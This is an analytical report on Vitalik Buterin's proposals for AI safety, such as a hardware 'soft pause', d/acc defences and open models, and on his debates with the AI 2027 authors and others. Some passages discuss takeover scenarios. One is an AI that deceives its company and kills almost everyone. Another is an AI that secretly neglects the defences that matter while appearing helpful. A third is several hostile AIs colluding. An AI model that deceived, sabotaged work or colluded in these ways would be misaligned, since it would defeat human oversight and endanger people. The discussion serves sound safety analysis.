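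A state with its own chip factories could also exempt its military by leaving the component out, and random inspections would catch this only if inspectors could enter military sites. Bostrom warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause exempting national security could push AI into the military, which has less openness and democratic oversight. He thought an international agreement with effective verification might avoid this, which supports Buterin's case for treating everyone alike.

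But Bostrom also feared that a tightly enforced global pause could become permanent. Buterin's design makes that more likely, because any one of the three bodies could keep every chip switched off by refusing to sign. Buterin had warned about this kind of power in the interview. He limits it to industrial hardware, but he doesn't explain who would choose the three bodies or how anyone could overrule them.

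Buterin admits that both liability and the soft pause are "temporary stopgaps". He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. That is a bold guess, because if the supercomputer were 100,000 times as powerful as the laptop, hardware and software together would have to become ten times more efficient every year. With slower gains, the pause would work for longer but still eventually lose its effect.

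He wants to use the time to build d/acc defences against the main ways an AI might take over, which are hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague and manipulating people. He claims that one year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. The COVID vaccines, which he praised in the interview for arriving within a year, are a good example. But in the same interview he complained that governments neglected indoor air filtering once the emergency passed, so urgency alone would not guarantee that governments built the right defences.

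### How defence connects with longevity

In 2025 Buterin added another axis to his chart of the four defensive domains, running from "survive" to "thrive", because he thought the same research often helps people do both. For example, cheap medical scanners might find hidden infections and cancers and also help connect brains to computers. The listing for *d/acc closing panel* (2024), a discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Dourado at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, already included longevity as a theme of d/acc.

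He makes the link to longevity mainly through viral persistence, in which a virus remains in the body long after the first illness. Researchers suspect that it causes long COVID, one of the subjects Balvi funds. Buterin added that it may also cause Alzheimer's disease. If so, he wrote, clearing persistent viruses from every type of tissue "may be key to solving aging".

Most of the recent evidence on Alzheimer's concerns herpes simplex, which stays in the nervous system for life. BMJ Group (2025) reported on an observational study that linked the type 1 virus to the disease, but cautioned that such a study cannot establish cause and effect. Many infected people have no symptoms or never seek treatment, so medical records miss them. Cleveland Clinic's *Herpesviruses May Contribute to Alzheimer’s Disease via Transposable Elements* describes research in which investigators analysed 80 million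 patient records and found fewer Alzheimer's diagnoses among people who had taken either of two herpes drugs. In laboratory-grown brain tissue, the same drugs partly reversed the harmful process that the investigators proposed as the cause. But people treated for herpes may differ from others in many ways that also affect their risk of dementia.

D.P. Devanand of Columbia University and his colleagues then ran the first clinical trial of the idea. They gave the herpes drug valacyclovir to 60 people with early Alzheimer's and signs of past herpes infection, and a placebo to another 60. According to *Valacyclovir Treatment of Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (2026), scores on a 70-point scale of cognitive impairment worsened over 78 weeks by 10.9 points with the drug and 6.9 with the placebo. Brain scans showed no clear difference in the proteins linked to the disease. The trial was small,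 but it gives doctors no reason to prescribe the drug for people who already have symptoms.

It does not refute the viral theory, because a virus might start the disease years before treatment could stop it. Devanand points out in Columbia University's *Antiviral Treatment Fails to Slow Early-Stage Alzheimer’s* that no controlled trial has tested whether long-term antiviral treatment prevents Alzheimer's. Buterin wrote "if true", and the hypothesis is still open. His next step, from Alzheimer's to ageing in general, is far more speculative, because even if a virus caused Alzheimer's, that would not show that viruses cause most of the other damage that comes with age.

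Buterin makes a sounder argument about who controls the medicine. He notes that the leading projects in anti-ageing drugs, vaccines and brain–computer interfaces are proprietary, which weakens public trust and encourages people to see the work as a race between rival teams. He wants better ways to fund open projects that benefit everyone. One of his proposals is deep funding, in which human jurors compare the value of a small sample of projects and competing AI models extend their judgements to the rest.

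### What a year's delay would cost

Buterin wants people to live far longer and also wants the ability to pause AI, but he doesn't calculate how many people might die because of a pause. A rough estimate can be made from Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the 8.2 billion people alive. If a safe superintelligence would immediately end ageing and every other cause of death, delaying it by a year would lead to all of those deaths.

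Let *p* be the risk of extinction if developers launch superintelligence now, and *q* the risk if they wait a year. On average, launching now saves a share 1 − *p* of the people alive today, and waiting saves 0.9925 × (1 − *q*). With Buterin's higher figure of 9 percent for *p*, waiting saves more people if *q* is below about 8.3 percent, which means the delay must remove about 0.7 percentage points of risk, or one thirteenth of the total. A two-year pause would have to bring the risk below about 7.6 percent.

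This calculation omits people not yet born, and counting them would make extinction far worse. It also omits permanent dictatorship, which Buterin fears as well, and any disaster that might happen during the delay. The figure of 62 million covers deaths from all causes, so waiting would lead to fewer avoidable deaths if superintelligence ended only ageing, or if its owners kept the treatment from most people. A lag between the launch and the cure would matter less, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the cure by a year.

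Bostrom's paper is the most detailed published work on this trade-off. He counts only people alive now and measures the result in years of life. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching superintelligence gives them a longer life on average than never building it, unless the risk of extinction exceeds 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This does not show that launching immediately is better than waiting for a safer launch, which Bostrom considers next.

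In his simplest model of timing, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the initial risk of extinction, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, *m*₀, at 1/40, or 2.5 percent. The real rate is about 0.75 percent, less than a third of that, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the initial risk is 9 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch immediately at Bostrom's death rate, but to wait nearly four years at the real one, or somewhat less after allowing for the gradual ageing of the people now alive. His simplest model is therefore biased towards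 haste over the range of delays that Buterin's soft pause would cover.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once general AI exists but before its full release, because researchers can learn most from the real system. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Buterin's soft pause would also come late, after warning signs. But waiting also carries danger from AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models this choice for a single laboratory, an extra month of research is worthwhile only if it removes more danger from later development than the laboratory faces while it waits.

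Whom to count matters more than any of these details. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objected that Bostrom leaves out future generations, and that most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence. Bostrom told a critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, but thought it could form part of a more plausible one.

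Economists have found that the answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. If that value falls steeply, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI would speed up growth.

The anti-ageing medicine that interests Buterin would affect the risk of dying during a pause in AI development. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that treatments developed without superintelligence will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Life extension that arrived before superintelligence would therefore give people much more time to make AI safe.

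## The reply to AI 2027 and the evidence since

In April 2025 former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and several others published AI 2027, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one ending OpenBrain slows down to make its AI's reasoning understandable, and the future goes well. In the other it keeps racing, trusts an AI that is deceiving it and loses control, and in mid-2030 a system called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

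In *My response to AI 2027*, published on 10 July, Buterin (2025) disputes this second ending. He leaves aside whether superintelligence would be hostile by default, but says that he expects it later than 2027 and that his arguments get stronger the more time there is. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a set of comments on the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) replied that he and his co-authors did not expect things to go quite that fast either, and regretted the title *AI 2027*.

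### A shorter timeline than Buterin's sum

Buterin illustrates a slower timeline by noting that the length of the tasks AI could do alone had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would be able to work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career in the mid-2030s. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours, about 16.3 doublings from one hour. At seven months each, the doublings would take 114 months and end in late 2034, consistent with Buterin's estimate.

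Progress has since sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR (2026) estimated that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would reach the length of a career after 11.5 more doublings, in spring 2030. This extrapolation combines two sets of tasks, because METR measured the 27 hours on newer and harder ones. The two horizon figures alone imply a doubling every 4.2 months, which would give late 2030.

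Neither date is a forecast of superintelligence, because METR's tasks are mostly software and a model that completes half of them still fails the rest. But the same calculation now gives a date more than four years earlier, close to the end of the AI 2027 scenario that Buterin was criticising, and leaves less of the time he was counting on. Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81* judged in July 2026 that AI 2027 had held up well so far, having predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

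### Cures without defences

Buterin's main objection is that AI 2027 is inconsistent. Even in the ending where everyone dies, AI 2027 has cures for cancer and ageing, as well as mind uploading, available by 2029. Yet people's defences stay roughly where they are today while the leading AI gains godlike powers. Buterin grants that many of his countermeasures would be slow to deploy today, but AI 2027 describes a world with more advanced technology. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

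Kokotajlo saw no contradiction. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies buy, merge with or crush their competitors, so AIs belonging to OpenBrain or DeepCent produce nearly all the wonderful inventions. This answers the charge of contradiction, since a cure for ageing can exist while its owner decides what else gets built. But the answer is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes, as Buterin does, that longevity and defence research will advance together. It also makes the scenario depend on power becoming very concentrated very early, and most of the remaining disagreement is about that.

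### Biological defence

Besides the clean indoor air he already favoured, Buterin would add sensors that alert people within hours of infection, and sequencing machines that monitor the environment for unknown viruses. PCR tests miss these viruses because they copy only known sequences. He also wants treatments that strengthen the immune system against many diseases. He expects some easy improvements because human immunity evolved when there were about eight million people, living mostly outdoors.

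Buterin estimates that better air quality would cut transmission fourfold, quick quarantine threefold, and a crude boost to immunity in the airways 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold cut. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says it would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak shrinks only when that number falls below one.

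| Assumption | Overall cut | New measles cases per infection |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Buterin's range | 20-fold | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| His three factors multiplied | 18-fold | 0.67 to 1 |
| Bottom of his range | 10-fold | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Clean air only halves transmission | 9-fold | 1.3 to 2 |
| Half of infections occur where the air is not clean | 7.2-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 |

An 18-fold cut is just enough to stop measles cases from growing, but a cut at the low end of Buterin's range would not be. The last two rows use less optimistic assumptions. Halving is the minimum effect he suggested for clean air in the 2024 interview, and the final row allows for homes and workplaces that never install the equipment. Existing vaccines could make up the difference for measles, but not for a new disease.

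Buterin does not expect people to win such a war cleanly. He aims for a high chance that any attack would partly fail, which he thinks would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. That might deter an AI in a hurry, but one that expected to grow stronger could wait. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than his story. He still thought a country with secure infrastructure would lose, because it would also have to beat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

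For the protections to save more than a few hobbyists, Buterin says, three conditions must hold:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone else's defences at once.
- It does not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the first could go either way, since governments might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir, or might choose local and open-source systems. Lukas Finnveden, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, doubted that police AIs could resist a national military. He suggested that a government could instead run different military units on AIs from different companies.

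### Secure software

Buterin still thinks that software security will favour defenders in the end, although many people consider the second condition hopeless. In addition to his 2024 argument about bug-finding tools, he says that programmers have got better at sandboxing, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does little harm elsewhere. He also shows a chart of falling bug rates, but it is weak evidence because he took the trend from a survey that he had an AI write.

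Buterin expects bugs to persist where people's intentions are hard to specify and in software where security matters little. He says neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. But the first must sometimes apply, since a hospital's rules on who may override a machine in an emergency are not easy to put into code. His argument from the scenario's own numbers is more persuasive. AI 2027 has a hundred million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they could not produce secure code, he argues, superintelligence would be far weaker than AI 2027 describes.

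Evidence from 2026 supports Buterin on what is technically possible. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, after first patching bugs in some of them. Experts once spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel. Each of Claude's proofs covers only particular properties. For one library, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

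Attackers were also quick to use AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Defenders therefore had most of what they needed but had not adopted it, and better tools alone will not fix that.

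Proofs about code also don't establish that the cryptography it uses is sound, so a program with no bugs is still unsafe if someone learns to break its cipher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, described statements from early December in which American agencies and companies including Apple, Google and OpenAI urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, designed to withstand quantum computers. Here too, the replacements already existed, and the agencies had to press people to use them.

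BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan* describes an early 2026 post by Buterin about an experiment in which AI took only weeks to draft software for Ethereum's plans up to 2030. He warned of massive caveats and urged Ethereum developers to put the time they saved into security, through testing, formal verification and multiple independent versions of the software.

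### Who would build the defences

To meet the third condition, Buterin wants a less uniform internet and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already checks links and rumours on the user's phone. He admits that it would take a long time for everyone to adopt such tools, and he would settle at first for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

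Kokotajlo replied that in the ending where everyone dies, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The AI-safety researcher Abram Demski extended this to all of Buterin's defences. He argued that AIs would produce all of them, that the best AIs would belong to one coalition, and that the coalition could fail to produce any defence that stood in its way, or produce a poor version. Demski added that even hundreds of AI companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

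The researcher Tom Davidson thought that an AI would find such sabotage risky, because OpenBrain's employees could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for another 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the employees would have reason to suspect the AI and could train it to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that the AI could work on plenty of impressive defences and neglect only the ones that mattered, and the employees would never agree on what the omission meant. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, and Davidson accepted that a real company would probably not go to so much trouble.

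Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a small lead matters. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected the work of making an AI safe to take longer than that. Davidson replied that large physical projects take years, for an AI as well as for its opponents, so a six-month lead should not be decisive.

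A six-month lead matters more when progress is faster. If time horizons double every seven months, the leader can do tasks 1.8 times as long as a rival six months behind. At METR's latest pace the ratio is 3.2, and if time horizons doubled every month it would be 64. Davidson's reply is convincing for air filters and factories, but less so for hacking and persuasion, which need hardly any construction. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites a July estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. So the present gap is about the size that Kokotajlo and Davidson argued over, though it could widen if AI began to improve itself much faster.

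Finnveden suggested that several hostile AIs might join forces and divide the spoils. Davidson thought any of them might betray the others to humans, who can offer rewards backed by courts. Finnveden liked the idea of such offers but doubted people would make them large enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, had not read Buterin's essay but objected to the general hope that defence will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of psychosis brought on by chatbots, and added that even COVID had not led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Buterin's own complaint that indoor air was neglected after the emergency is evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario running to about 2035, showing who builds the defences and when. The request was fair, because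 Buterin rarely says who would build the defences in his essay or when.

### Slowing down, open models and China

Buterin concludes that people can influence how easily a leading AI could destroy everyone else. He still wants to delay superintelligence, because he thinks its arrival in ten years would be safer than in three, and in thirty safer still. He favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for militaries, and notes that the technology for making chips secure would also help inspectors verify the treaty. He supports alignment research, meaning work to make AIs behave well, as long as it does not become work to make them more capable.

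Buterin disagrees with much of the AI-safety movement about open models and China. He argues that if defence becomes hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead, then opposing open models and racing to beat China both add to the danger. He does not think open source justifies accelerating the most advanced AI. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open source and the danger of a single dominant AI. The main recommendation Kokotajlo rejected was that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. He said that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour, and that the most powerful AIs would have to be trustworthy in any case.

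The open models that let defenders keep up also help attackers, a drawback that Buterin hardly discusses in the essay. The National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers were using cheap open models in the autumn of 2026.

### His statements since August 2025

In January 2025, Buterin gave a range of five to fifty years for superintelligence. No newer estimate from him has come to light since, nor has any substantial new statement on longevity. He has said much more about control of AI. In a post on 9 February 2026, which ForkLog reproduced, he returned to the connection between Ethereum and AI. He objected to the phrase "work on AGI" because it suggests doing something that someone else would do two months later anyway.

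Buterin wants the world to survive and people to keep their freedom, without AIs forcing them into retirement or an elite permanently taking power from them. In the short term, he proposes tools for using AI privately, and payments and deposits on Ethereum that let AIs with different owners work together. He also wants people to have AI models on their own computers that check transactions before they are signed, and AI help with voting and markets that demand more attention than people have. A model that checks payments is a small version of the loyal assistant he described in 2025, and it raises the same problem, because its owner has to trust it.

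Ten days later he criticised a developer's plan for an autonomous AI agent. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him as opposing a longer "feedback distance" between humans and AIs, which he said currently produces slop instead of solving useful problems. That May he returned to the dangers of relying too much on AI in an interview, Buterin, Dew and Pande's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (2026).

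In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, followed its forecast with a recommendation, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. This is much closer than AI 2027 to the balance of power that Buterin had asked for.

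Two days later, Buterin replied that people who called the plan naive about cooperation did not notice how naive their own assumptions were. According to the Russian state outlet RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios* (2026), he was unsure which side would prove right. He was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, but worried about proposals that would leave control to a few governments or companies. He suggested agreeing in advance on signs of serious danger, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. Such an agreement would spare governments an argument during an emergency, but it would not help against the AI in AI 2027, which gives no such sign until it is strong enough to win.

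In *Contra Scott on SURA*, his most recent essay on the subject, dated 28 November, Buterin (2026) disagrees with Scott Alexander, whom he has admired since he was a teenager. The essay describes two schools of thought, one that expects AI to be as important as the industrial revolution without yet replacing everything people do, and another that thinks an AI able to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Buterin claims only medium confidence in his own views and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy".

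SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") is the idea that employees who think their AI company is reckless should resign and warn the public. Alexander opposes it and wants to keep open what he calls plan C. Under that plan, the companies that care most about safety would get as far ahead as possible, pause together when AI was about to become dangerous, and use their lead to make one system safe. They would release that system just before their rivals caught up.

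Alexander once praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argues that plan C fails this standard because every company can believe that it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his warning that if several companies adopted the plan, each would begin to see the others' progress as a threat.

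Alexander replied that his first choice was a pause that everyone accepted, including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him accepting that the companies might fail to agree on one. Alexander and Buterin therefore disagree mostly about what to do when negotiation fails. Plan C would provide some time for safety work, but very little if the lead were only the four to seven months that separate closed and open models in cyber ability. Releasing more models openly, as Buterin prefers, would leave even less time.

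Instead of plan C, Buterin wants defensive tools to be widely available, along with the cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight that EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) lists. He also proposes a "transparent sandbox", which would divide a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) between several countries. Like the three signatures in his soft pause, this would prevent any one organisation from running the model alone. If the model needed every part to work, any one country could also switch it off. A company could avoid dividing its weights by keeping its project secret.
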